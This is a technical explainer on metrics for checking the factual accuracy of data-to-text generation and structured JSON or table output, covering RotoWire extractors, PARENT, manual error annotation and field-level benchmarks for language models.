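Suppose the samples are 10 and 12 and the outcome is 11. Both samples miss by 1, so the first term is 1. The four ways to draw X and X′ give distances of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. The score is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Samples of 1 and 21 have the same average as 10 and 12, but their score is 10 − 5 = 5. If every sample is the same, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error.

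Subtracting for disagreement between samples favors forecasts that represent uncertainty correctly. If the outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 12, a forecast of 10 misses by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, so its average error is 1. A forecast of 11 always misses by 1. A forecast with both 10 and 12 as samples describes the situation correctly, but its average distance from the outcome is also 1. Without the second term, all three would tie. With it, the forecast that includes both values scores 0.5 and the other two score 1. In general, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe.

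With only a few samples, the score can depend heavily on whether the calculation pairs each sample with itself. Some programs leave these pairs out, which raises the average distance between 10 and 12 from 1 to 2 and lowers the score in the first example from 0.5 to 0. Like absolute error, CRPS keeps the unit of the quantity, so scores for temperature and rainfall need a common scale before averaging.

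## Checking each fact in text written from data

Data-to-text generation means writing prose from structured data, such as a report on a basketball game from a table of scores. The binding problem is that such a report can contain only correct numbers and still be false if it attaches one of them to the wrong team or player.

Suppose the reference is "The Hawks beat the Heat 103 - 95". The candidate "The Heat beat the Hawks 103 - 95" names the wrong winner, but it has the same eight tokens, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0 and its ROUGE-L is 0.75. "Miami lost 103 - 95 in Atlanta" is true, since the Heat play for Miami and the Hawks for Atlanta, but its ROUGE-1 is 0.4. A measure that ignores labels, like RNSS for charts, would also miss the wrong winner in the first candidate, because 103 and 95 are both right. A program that checks facts has to work out what each number describes and then check it against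 the data.

### Turning text back into data

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced a way to check each fact in text written from data, along with RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professionally written reports on NBA basketball games. The reports average 337 words, and each comes with tables of team and player statistics that hold 628 records on average. A record is a triple of entity, value and type, such as (Miami Heat, 95, POINTS). A system that writes these reports has to choose a few dozen records at most, put them in a sensible order and describe them correctly.

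To check a generated report, a program called an extractor turns its sentences back into triples. It finds the names and numbers in each sentence and considers every possible pair. For each pair, a neural classifier predicts the type of record, or "none" if the name and the number are unrelated. "The Hawks beat the Heat 103 - 95" contains four pairs. The extractor should label Hawks–103 and Heat–95 as POINTS and the other two as unrelated. Both triples are in the data, so both facts are correct. From "The Heat beat the Hawks 103 - 95" it should get (Heat, 103, POINTS) and (Hawks, 95, POINTS), and neither is in the data. (The example table printed in the paper seems to have the two team names swapped, which is a binding error of its own.)

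The extractor's training labels come from matching human-written sentences to the tables, so nobody had to label sentences by hand. If a sentence contains "Dwight Howard" and "17", and the table gives Howard 17 rebounds, the pair is labeled REBOUNDS. If a pair matches more than one type, as when a player has five assists and five rebounds, either label counts as correct in training.

Wiseman and colleagues calculated three measures from the triples:

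- Relation generation is the share of the candidate's triples that are in the data. The number of correct triples is reported with it.
- Content selection compares the candidate's triples with those extracted from the reference, and gives precision and recall.
- Content ordering compares the order of the two lists of triples. It counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours needed to turn one list into the other, and converts the result to a score on which 100 means identical.

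Suppose the reference gives the final score and Dwight Howard's 23 points and 17 rebounds. The candidate is "The Hawks beat the Heat 103 - 95. Tyler Johnson scored 23 points and Paul Millsap had 9 rebounds."

| Extracted triple | In the data? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| (Hawks, 103, POINTS) | Yes | Yes |
| (Heat, 95, POINTS) | Yes | Yes |
| (Tyler Johnson, 23, POINTS) | No, he scored 27 | No |
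| (Paul Millsap, 9, REBOUNDS) | Yes | No |

Relation generation is 3/4. Content selection precision and recall are both 2/4, because the reference also has four triples and the candidate contains two of them. Millsap's rebounds are correct, but the human writer left them out.

### BLEU against the extracted facts

Wiseman and colleagues compared several neural networks with a simple template. The template has one sentence for the result, six for the statistics of the six highest-scoring players and one about the next games. The best network could copy values directly from the table. These are the results on the test set:

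| Measure | Template | Best neural system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (out of 100) | 6.78 | 14.49 |
| Extracted facts that are in the data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Correct facts per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Content selection, precision | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Content selection, recall | 64.7% | 27.2% |
| Content ordering (out of 100) | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The neural system has more than twice the BLEU score of the template, but more than a quarter of the facts extracted from its output are wrong. A developer who relied on BLEU would have picked the less accurate system.

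The human evaluation in the 2017 study left out the template, but *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) included it. For 30 games, crowdworkers read four sentences from each report and counted the facts that the tables supported and those they contradicted. The last two columns below compare the share of supported facts with the extractor's result on the whole test set.

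| Writer | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Share supported | Relation generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 6.98 | 0.21 | 97% | 99.9% |
| Best 2017 neural system | 3.19 | 1.09 | 75% | 74.8% |
| Puduppully and colleagues' system | 4.90 | 0.90 | 84% | 87.5% |
| Human journalist | 2.98 | 0.28 | 91% | – |

The extractor and the crowdworkers ranked the three systems the same way, and their percentages are close. The extractor seems to work well for comparing whole systems on facts that the tables contain.

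The template was worse at choosing facts and at readability. Fewer than one in five of its facts were ones the human writer had chosen. Puduppully and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two reports was more coherent. Each source's score was the percentage of times its report was judged better minus the percentage of times it was judged worse. The human reports scored 16.0, while the template and the 2017 neural system both scored −4.9. Every template report has the same eight sentences, six of which list a player's statistics.

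The extractor also misses false claims about future games. In the template's last sentence, one team always plays the Dallas Mavericks next and the other plays the Bulls, whoever their real opponents are. The template still scores above 99 percent on relation generation, because the tables have no record of future games and the extractor doesn't extract them.

### What the extractor needs

The original extractor predicted types with over 90 percent accuracy, but it found only about 60 percent of the relations the data supported, partly because a bug made it skip numbers written as words. After Puduppully and colleagues fixed the bug, the extractor found about 80 percent. With the fix and a corrected dataset, the 2017 system's count of correct facts per report rose from 12.8 to 23.7. Its writing had not improved, so counts from before and after the fix aren't comparable.

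The extractor also depends on basketball statistics being regular. It can find names by matching them against a list of players and teams, and all games have the same types of record. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had to train a new extractor for WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies paired with tables from Wikipedia (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019). Professions, genres and places of death vary far more than points and rebounds, and the new extractor's F1 was only 35.1 percent.

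### PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues therefore proposed PARENT, a measure that needs no extractor. It compares the candidate's n-grams with the source table as well as the reference. Using the table also helps when references contain facts missing from it, which a system couldn't be expected to know. In WikiBio, 62 percent of the references contained such facts.

One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table says that he was a drummer born in Seattle, Washington, but it doesn't mention the band. Three candidates begin with his name, his dates and the words "was a drummer", but end differently:

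| End of the candidate | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing more) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU is highest for the invented band. PARENT puts the three in the right order.

PARENT starts by giving each n-gram g a weight for how well the table supports it. In the simpler of its two versions, this is the share of the n-gram's tokens that occur anywhere in the table:

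w(g) = (tokens of g that occur in the table) / (tokens of g)

For precision, each n-gram in the candidate gets a credit of 1 if it is in the reference and w(g) if it isn't. "Seattle, Washington" therefore gets full credit from the table, while "Grateful Dead" gets none. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate.

Recall has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the candidate covers, counting each n-gram by its weight:

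Recall of the reference = (total w of the reference n-grams in the candidate) / (total w of all reference n-grams)

"Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so a candidate loses nothing by leaving it out. The second part measures how much of the table the candidate covers. For each table entry, the program finds the longest common subsequence of the entry and the candidate, divides its length by the length of the entry, and averages the results. It then combines the two parts:

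Recall = (recall of the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall of the table)^λ

λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the table gets. As in BLEU, the program takes geometric means over n-grams of one to four tokens. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of texts for 1,100 tables and asked which was better. Across four very different systems, the Pearson correlation with human preferences was 0.91 for PARENT, 0.55 for BLEU and 0.52 for ROUGE. Across 13 versions of one network, it was 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so tuning the network by ROUGE would tend to make it worse. An F1 score based on their extractor did as well as PARENT on the 13 versions, even though the extractor made many mistakes.

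PARENT is much less reliable for single texts. It agreed with the crowdworkers on about 60 percent of pairs, compared with 56 percent for BLEU and 50 percent for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human choices.

PARENT also doesn't solve the binding problem. Its weights depend on whether a token occurs in any cell of the table, not on whether it's the right cell. If the table gives Johnson 27 points and Howard 23, the n-gram "Johnson 23" has a weight of 1. This matters less in WikiBio, where each table describes one person, but a text that swaps someone's dates of birth and death would still get full credit for most of its n-grams.

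### Marking errors by hand

People can check whether a number belongs to the right player, as well as statements that don't correspond to a single table cell. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked annotators to mark each error in a report, assign it to a category and supply a correction. The categories are wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, misleading context, statements that can't be checked, and other errors.

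Three crowdworkers marked the errors in each report, and a majority vote decided which ones counted. To qualify, workers had to find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 people who tried, four passed and three took the job. Each worker took roughly 25 minutes to check a report of about 300 words, and the total cost per report was about 30 dollars.

Binding errors can be counted in more than one way. If a report says that Lou Williams had 30 points and six rebounds, but those were Solomon Hill's figures, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter asked for the correction with the fewest changes, so this counts as one error. Some binding errors don't involve a false triple. One report praises Marc Gasol for leading the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team.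 An extractor would find his 15 points in the table and count them as correct, whereas the annotators mark a context error.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a true statement that isn't in the data counts as an error. Thomson and Reiter count only statements that are false in the real world as errors, so a correct guess about a team's next opponent is acceptable. Dhingra and colleagues told their crowdworkers to count any information that isn't in the table against a text, even if it is true. The first rule is closer to what readers of sports news care about, but the second makes more sense for a medical report, where a system that guesses is dangerous even when it happens to be right.

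The annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports from three neural systems, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. Thomson and Reiter then ran an improved version of the relation generation extractor on the same reports. It detected 34 percent of the wrong numbers and 39 percent of the wrong names. It can't detect the other categories, so it caught only about a quarter of all the errors. 57 percent of the number errors it reported were real.

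Catching many of the missed errors required a calculation. The tables gave points for each quarter, so the extractor couldn't check a claim about the first half. It also couldn't check "double-double", meaning a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. The systems almost always used the term incorrectly.

A high relation generation score was misleading for one of the three systems. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues, 2019) reported a BLEU score of 17.5 and a relation generation precision of 89.5 percent, with about 24 extracted facts per report, which implies two or three wrong facts in each. But Thomson and Reiter's annotators found an average of 15 errors per report in seven of the system's reports. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a published sports story should have fewer than one error.

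In a later contest, four teams tried to find the same kinds of error more cheaply. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, compared the teams' methods on 30 new reports with 622 errors. The best automatic method generated simple true sentences from the game data. For each sentence of the report, it selected the most similar true sentences and gave them to a language model trained to mark errors. The method found 69 percent of the errors, and 76 percent of the errors it marked were real. A person who started from another team's automatic suggestions did better, at 84 and 88 percent.

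All the automatic methods missed 84 of the errors. Some involved comparisons, such as a team "out-scoring" its opponent 28–28. Others were claims that someone was the "only other" player to reach ten points. To check such a claim, a program has to find every player on the team with at least ten points and confirm that the report has already mentioned the others.

### Checking text from language models

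Large language models still make these errors. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B summarise 30 NBA games from lists of more than 450 plays. They gave the models the same plays as unstructured text, as a table and as JSON, and marked errors by hand instead of using BLEU or ROUGE. The 180 summaries had 3,312 errors.

| Input | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
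|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Even with JSON, that is roughly ten errors per summary. The older neural systems in Thomson and Reiter's first study made about seven errors per 100 words, although they worked from different data. Both new models sometimes made binding errors that credited LeBron James with baskets a less famous teammate had scored. Llama and Qwen date from 2024, so current models may well make fewer mistakes.

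Manual annotation is still slow, taking 30 to 60 minutes per summary, and some categories are hard to apply consistently. When a second annotator checked nine summaries, the two annotators agreed on 96 percent of the number errors but only 31 percent of the subjective wording errors, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment".

Higher overlap scores do not guarantee accuracy for newer models either. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compared models that write one token after another with diffusion models, which fill in many tokens over several rounds. Some diffusion models scored much higher on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, but manual evaluation suggested that closer agreement with the references did not necessarily mean fewer factual errors.

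Language models can also do the extraction. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) trains models to compare a text directly with its source triples. The models label each triple as correct, incorrect or omitted, and list any extra facts in the text. In one example, the data has five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, omits the year of her death, and adds her move to Paris and her husband's name.

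Precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra) = 3/6 = 0.5

Recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted) = 3/5 = 0.6

F1 is 0.55, and the labels show what to fix. The two extra facts are true, but they count as errors because they aren't in the data.

A program created the training examples by adding, removing or changing triples in correct pairs of data and text. Some changes swapped the subject and object of a triple, so the model saw binding errors during training. The best of the trained models averaged an F1 of 91.7 percent on artificial errors made the same way from WebNLG, a collection of short texts that each cover a handful of facts. GPT-5.1, which received only instructions, averaged 59.2 percent. Extra facts were the hardest for both, at 81.3 and 18.0 percent. A model can copy an incorrect or omitted triple from the data, but it has to write the triple for an extra fact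 itself, and this test accepted only exact matches.

The trained models' advantage almost disappeared on natural errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested them on KELM, a large collection of automatically written texts with many mistakes. Their best model had an F1 of 68.9 percent and GPT-5.1 had 68.1, a difference well within the margin of error. The test may also have favoured the trained model slightly, because the human annotators started from XQDT's list of errors. GPT-5.1 found more errors (86.5 against 74.1 percent) but raised more false alarms.

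Other evaluators use a language model to mark errors in the text itself instead of checking triples. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) prompts the model to list each wrong phrase with a reason and one of four labels: incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. The labels resemble Thomson and Reiter's categories and cover misleading statements that contain no false triple.

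Claims about a whole table still need a calculation. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) has language models write statements about patterns across a statistical table, using quantifiers such as "most", and checks them by running code on the data. Running code could also check many of the claims the basketball extractors missed, such as a half-time score or a double-double, if the program first translates the sentence into the right calculation.

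## Comparing JSON records and tables field by field

A program can only check the facts in a basketball report after an extractor has found them. A JSON record saves that step, because every value already has a name. Here is a reference record for a small invoice:

`{"customer": "Acme", "invoice": 48213, "total": 340}`

Field order has no meaning in JSON. A program that reads the total gets 340 wherever the field appears. BLEU, however, treats the record as a string of 21 tokens, 15 of them punctuation marks.

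| Candidate | BLEU | What a program can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same fields, with the total first | 0.815 | Three correct values |
| Total of 341 instead of 340 | 0.909 | Two correct values |
| Closing brace missing | 0.951 | Nothing |

BLEU ranks the three candidates in exactly the wrong order. Moving a field breaks up the n-grams around it, even though the data stays the same. The missing brace lowers the score only through a small brevity penalty, because all the remaining n-grams match.

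### From a string to a list of values

To compare records field by field, a program parses the output, checks it against a schema, flattens it into a list of values, aligns that list with the reference, compares the values and combines the results into a score. Choices made at each step can change that score.

Parsing turns the string into data, and it either works or fails. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model left out one comma after a closing brace deep inside a long record, and the parser rejected the whole record. It gives such output a zero and doesn't try to repair it. Other evaluators, such as the one in *AgenticIE* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025), first clean up malformed braces and other formatting mistakes. The strict rule makes sense if the output goes straight into another program, and the lenient one if the real system also has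 a repair step. Scores from the two rules aren't comparable.

The next check is schema compliance. A schema lists the fields a record should have, their data types and which fields are required. If the schema requires the total to be a number, "340" in quotation marks fails, because the quotation marks make it text. A total of 900 passes even if the correct total is 340, because the schema doesn't contain the right answer.

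Flattening then gives every leaf value a path that shows where it belongs. If the invoice also has a list of two items, the result looks like this (programs usually count list positions from 0):

| Path | Value |
|---|---|
| customer | Acme |
| invoice | 48213 |
| total | 340 |
| items.0.name | Desk |
| items.0.price | 220 |
| items.1.name | Lamp |
| items.1.price | 120 |

Comparing values path by path solves the binding problem. If a model swaps the two prices, the record still contains all the right tokens, but two paths have the wrong value. Checking that the prices add up to the total is a separate step because it requires arithmetic across several fields.

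Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, calculate these measures from the flattened records:

Value accuracy = (reference paths for which the candidate has exactly the right value) / (reference paths)

Path recall = (paths in both records) / (reference paths)

Path precision = (paths in both records) / (candidate paths)

Structure coverage = F1 of path precision and path recall

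Suppose a candidate for the invoice has a total of 341, leaves out the price of the lamp and adds a currency field. It has six of the seven reference paths, so path recall is 6/7. One of its own seven paths is not in the reference, so path precision is also 6/7 and structure coverage is 0.857. Five values are right, so value accuracy is 5/7, or 0.714. The currency field doesn't affect value accuracy because the formula only counts reference paths.

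Output that doesn't parse or that violates the schema gets zero on all of these measures. For text sources, value accuracy also becomes zero if structure coverage is below 0.95, so the invoice candidate would get 0 instead of 0.714, even if the schema allowed both the missing price and the added currency. For images and audio, the reduction is gradual.

The zero rule matches how software treats a broken record, but it makes a low value accuracy harder to interpret. A model that gets every value right but often omits a bracket can score the same as one with perfect brackets and many wrong values. Schema compliance therefore needs its own column next to value accuracy, and Singh and colleagues report both.

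### Valid records with wrong values

The benchmark has 5,000 text records, 209 records from document images and 115 from recorded meetings. The text records combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The 21 models received written transcripts of the meetings and text that software had read from the images, rather than the recordings and images themselves, so the test measures extraction and not image or speech recognition.

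These were the models with the highest value accuracy on each kind of source:

| Source | Best model | Values right | Records that comply with the schema | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. Its records passed the schema check 99.3 percent of the time, but only 46.9 percent (excluding audio) were entirely right. Compliance was nearly perfect for most models on text and more uneven on the other sources. On audio, GPT-5.4 complied only 86.9 percent of the time, while Qwen3-30B complied 99.1 percent of the time but got fewer than one in five values right.

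Such errors are hard to notice. In one meeting, the speakers give a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model's record has "25 to 35". The field and type are correct and the value is plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript or the reference reveals the mistake.

The audio score is low partly because the comparison is strict. It marks "First of December" wrong if the reference has "December 1st", and an ISBN wrong if it lacks the prefix "ISBN:". Singh and colleagues also calculate a softer score, faithfulness, which is the F1 of the words the two values share, averaged over all the fields. On audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a faithfulness of 46.4 percent and a value accuracy of 23.7 percent. The true share of acceptable values could be higher than 23.7 percent, but faithfulness doesn't show how much higher, because "25 to 35" also gets partial credit.

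The models also ran with reasoning switched off where possible. Singh and colleagues argue that the answer is already in the source, so extraction is more like lookup than problem-solving. That may be true of an invoice, but it's less convincing for a question that draws on two Wikipedia passages or an hour of conversation. The models might do better with reasoning on. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the text references still contain an error. One of the 21 models is their own, and it came sixth overall.

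### Matching the items of a list

This benchmark treats every list as ordered, because an item's position is part of its path. If a model leaves out one item, every later item shifts to the wrong position. Suppose the reference list is A, B, C, D and the candidate is B, C, D. Position 0 has B instead of A, positions 1 and 2 are wrong for the same reason, and position 3 is empty. The candidate scores 0 out of 4, although it contains three of the four items.

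Another method finds the best pairs first, regardless of position, which gives 3 out of 4. A third method, the longest common subsequence, matches whole items in the same order, as ROUGE-L does for words.

| Candidate | By position | Best pairs | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B, A, C, D | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| D, C, B, A | 0/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 |

The right method depends on what the list means. If it gives the finishing order of a race, 0 out of 4 is a fair score for B, C, D, because every remaining runner has the wrong place. The order of skills on a CV doesn't matter, so best pairs are the obvious choice. The longest common subsequence suits a timeline, where order matters but a missing first event doesn't make the later ones wrong. Singh and colleagues give receipt items as an example of a list whose order matters, which is debatable because missing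 the first item doesn't change the price of the second. They acknowledge that their rule can be too harsh on lists without a meaningful order.

Finding the best pairs takes more work when each item is a record with several fields. The program can calculate the share of matching fields for every possible pair and then choose the set of pairs with the highest total, much as RNSS does for the numbers in a chart. If the items have an identifier, such as a product code, pairing by that is simpler and easier to explain. Either way, the program needs to pair whole items to avoid the binding problem. If it compares the names as one list and the prices as another, an output that swaps the prices of a desk and a lamp gets full marks.

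Some items should stay unpaired. If the reference has a chair and the candidate has a bookcase, pairing them produces a few wrong values, when the real errors are one missing item and one invented item. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington et al., 2026) uses a language model to pair items. The model returns the matched pairs and the unmatched items from both the reference and the candidate. The program uses these to calculate precision, recall and F1 for the list, then compares the matched items field by field. A language model can pair "ABC Corp" with "ABC Corporation", which an exact comparison can't, but it can also make a wrong match that lowers the score of a correct record.

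### Choosing a comparison for each field

Once each value has a counterpart, the program has to check whether the two are close enough. A single rule for all fields works badly because exact matching is too strict for company names and tolerant text comparison is too lax for account numbers.

Ferguson and colleagues therefore put the rule for each field in the schema:

| Kind of field | Comparison |
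|---|---|
| Identifiers and codes | Exact match |
| Status labels | Exact match, ignoring capitals |
| Text that may contain typos | Number of character edits |
| Amounts | Numerical tolerance, 0.1 percent by default |
| Free text | A language model decides whether the meaning is the same |

This lets people who know the subject set the standard without writing code. They can also instruct the language model, for example to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent.

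Empty fields need a rule too. A field can have a value, be explicitly empty (null in JSON) or be absent from the record. If a contract names a guarantor and the candidate has no such field, the error is an omission. If the contract has no guarantor, the reference is null, and any name in the candidate is invented. Both errors affect one field, but the invented guarantor is usually more dangerous because the record looks complete.

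*ExtractBench* consists of 35 PDF documents with 12,867 values that people extracted by hand. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made 210 attempts. Only 51 percent of the attempts produced valid output. The models got 72.9 percent of the fields right within the valid records, but 4.6 percent overall if every field in an invalid record is counted as wrong.

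The 4.6 percent figure is low largely because no model produced a valid record for any quarterly or annual company report. These reports have a schema of 369 fields and make up 84 percent of all the fields in the calculation. Without them, the figure is 28.0 percent. The 72.9 percent figure is biased upward because the valid records tended to be the easier ones.

Of the 103 invalid outputs, 41 were empty responses and 31 were records with an extra comma before a closing bracket, which a repair program could have removed. Another 20 occurred because Anthropic's system didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. These failures are obstacles for a user, but they don't measure how well a model reads a document.

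Even among valid records, the result depends on what counts as one field. For tables of sports results, 90 percent of the output was valid, but only 12.5 percent of the fields passed. The schema has 12 fields, and some are lists of athletes that contain further lists. A whole list can fail because of differences in its structure, even when most of the values in it are right.

### Forcing the output to fit the schema

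To prevent formatting errors, model providers offer constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit the schema. This should bring compliance close to 100 percent, but when Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, the share of valid output fell from 51 to 37 percent, partly because the providers' systems refused some of the more complex schemas. All three providers rejected the CV schema, so no attempts on CVs were valid, compared with 26 of 42 with ordinary prompts.

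For simpler schemas the method works as intended, but it changes the kind of error. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 short messages, such as requests for sick leave or IT support. Each record had between five and about nine values. They compared a prompt that contained the schema and an example with the same prompt plus enforcement of the schema. These are the totals for all models:

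| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Perfect records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Almost all the failed outputs disappeared, but the number of perfect records fell slightly. Some of the additional wrong values come from outputs that had previously failed and so contained no values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 433 perfect records to 364.

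The shift matters because a program can detect a missing field and request another attempt, while a wrong value in a complete record goes unnoticed. Measuring only compliance would miss these wrong values and make enforcement look like a great success.

### Average accuracy and perfect records

Tenckhoff and colleagues also found that scores for fields can be much higher than scores for whole records. GPT-4o had a field F1 of 0.96, but only 52 percent of its records were perfect. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, had a field F1 of 0.95 but a whole-record score of 0.03. The gap is wider because their F1 gives partial credit for nearly correct text and for numbers written as text.

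If each value in a record independently has a 98 percent chance of being right, a record with 50 values is entirely right only 36 percent of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur together because one misunderstanding can affect many fields. Two systems with the same average field accuracy can therefore produce very different numbers of perfect records.

Results for newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, tested 18 systems in November 2026 on 100 artificial documents with a total of 2,622 pages. (Despite the name, their work builds on a different benchmark from the one by Ferguson and colleagues.) They designed the documents to be hard, since many extraction systems now score above 95 percent on most older benchmarks. Some contain rules that change the meaning of a table many pages away, and others require the system to follow lines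 in a diagram. The score for each document is:

Value F1 = 2 × (correct values) / (candidate values + reference values)

Unlike value accuracy, this formula lowers the score for extra fields. The final score is the average over documents. Pooling all the values would distort the result, because 22 of the 100 documents contain 84 percent of them.

| System | Average value F1 | Documents entirely right |
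|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| LlamaExtract, highest tier | 92.7% | 56% |

If errors were independent, an accuracy of about 93 percent would leave only 3 percent of 50-value documents without a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes in 61 percent of all documents, even though many have far more than 50 values, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of them. For example, a note on page 2 of a report on investment holdings explains that certain amendments replace all the earlier tables. A system that misses the note and copies the original table gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong.

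The two measures also rank the top systems differently. GPT-6 Astra has the better average, while Claude Opus 5.5 has slightly more perfect documents. The number of perfect documents better reflects the cost to a company that has to send every faulty document to a person, while the average is more relevant to someone calculating statistics from thousands of records.

A difference of two documents in a single run is too small to establish which system is better. The results also depend on the time limit, which was three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, the share for Claude Opus 5.5 would have been 51 percent. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract. They used trial runs of some of the same systems to choose documents that were difficult enough, so the 61 percent applies to deliberately hard cases and is not an estimate for ordinary invoices.

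### Nested data as trees

Comparing fields by path can exaggerate a structural mistake. If a record has twenty fields under "user.address" and the model puts them directly under "user", all twenty paths are wrong, even though restoring the missing "address" level would correct them all.

Tree edit distance counts such repairs. It treats a record as a tree in which each field is a node and the fields inside it are its children. The distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and renamings that turns one tree into the other. Deleting a node moves its children up a level, and inserting one can place it above existing nodes, so the address mistake counts as one change. The method works for anything with a hierarchy.

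Zhao and colleagues turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1, which they call normalised tree edit distance (NTED) even though a higher score is better:

NTED = 1 − (number of changes) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

They pair it with content semantic accuracy (CSA). For each leaf value, the program creates a triple of path, field name and value. CSA is the number of triples in both records divided by the number of different triples in either:

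CSA = (triples in both) / (triples in either)

Suppose the reference is `{"user": {"name": "Alice", "city": "Paris"}}` and the candidate is `{"user": {"name": "Alice"}, "city": "Paris"}`. The model has put the city outside the user. Each tree has six nodes, counting the root, the three fields and the two values. Turning the reference into the candidate takes two edits. Deleting "user" moves the name and the city up to the root, and "user" is then inserted again above the name alone. NTED is therefore 1 − 2/6, or 0.667. The records share only one of three distinct triples, the one for the name, so CSA is 0.333. Both records contain the same tokens, so ROUGE-1 is 1.

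Zhao and colleagues treat the trees as ordered, so swapping two fields can lower NTED even though the data stays the same. This can undo NTED's advantage over BLEU, but sorting the fields alphabetically before the comparison avoids the problem. Field order doesn't affect CSA, because it compares sets.

To test models without human annotators, Zhao and colleagues start from existing data. A program describes each record in plain sentences, for instance that under the path root/users/id there is a node with the value "101". The model has to turn the description back into JSON, XML or another format, and the program compares the result with the original. These are the average scores of two models on nested data:

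| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | CSA | NTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.631 | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.835 | 0.363 | 0.739 | 0.794 |

The small Llama model does clearly better than DeepSeek-R1 on ROUGE-1 and BLEU, but DeepSeek-R1 does better on CSA, and the two are practically tied on NTED. CSA comes closest to measuring success because the task was to reproduce the data exactly. Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.506 even though its output was almost entirely wrong, with a CSA of only 0.114.

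Zhao and colleagues also argue that CSA and NTED are better because they vary more between outputs than BLEU and ROUGE do. This is weaker evidence than the reversal above and the individual failures, since random scores would also vary a great deal. Stronger evidence still would be that records with a higher CSA cause fewer problems in real software, which the study didn't test.

### Tables

The same table can be written in CSV, HTML or Markdown, and overlap metrics comparing these versions would mostly measure differences in punctuation. Zhao and colleagues parse every format into headers, rows and cells, which makes results comparable across formats. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had a CSA of 0.97 for Markdown tables and 0.63 for HTML tables.

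In a CSV file, commas separate the columns. One model wrote the balance 20,590.90 without quotation marks, so the comma split it into 20 and 590.90. The row had six cells instead of five, and everything after the balance was in the wrong column. BLEU was 0.957 and CSA was 0.566.

For tables, Zhao and colleagues make the row and column numbers part of the path, so a table with its columns in a different order loses points. They argue that the software receiving the data often relies on position. When a person will read the table, or when the software finds columns by name, it makes more sense to match columns by their headers and rows by a key such as a date or product code, then compare the cells. The headers should also have their own score. Otherwise a single misspelled header can make a whole column of correct values count as wrong, as *SIMPLOT* found with chart data.

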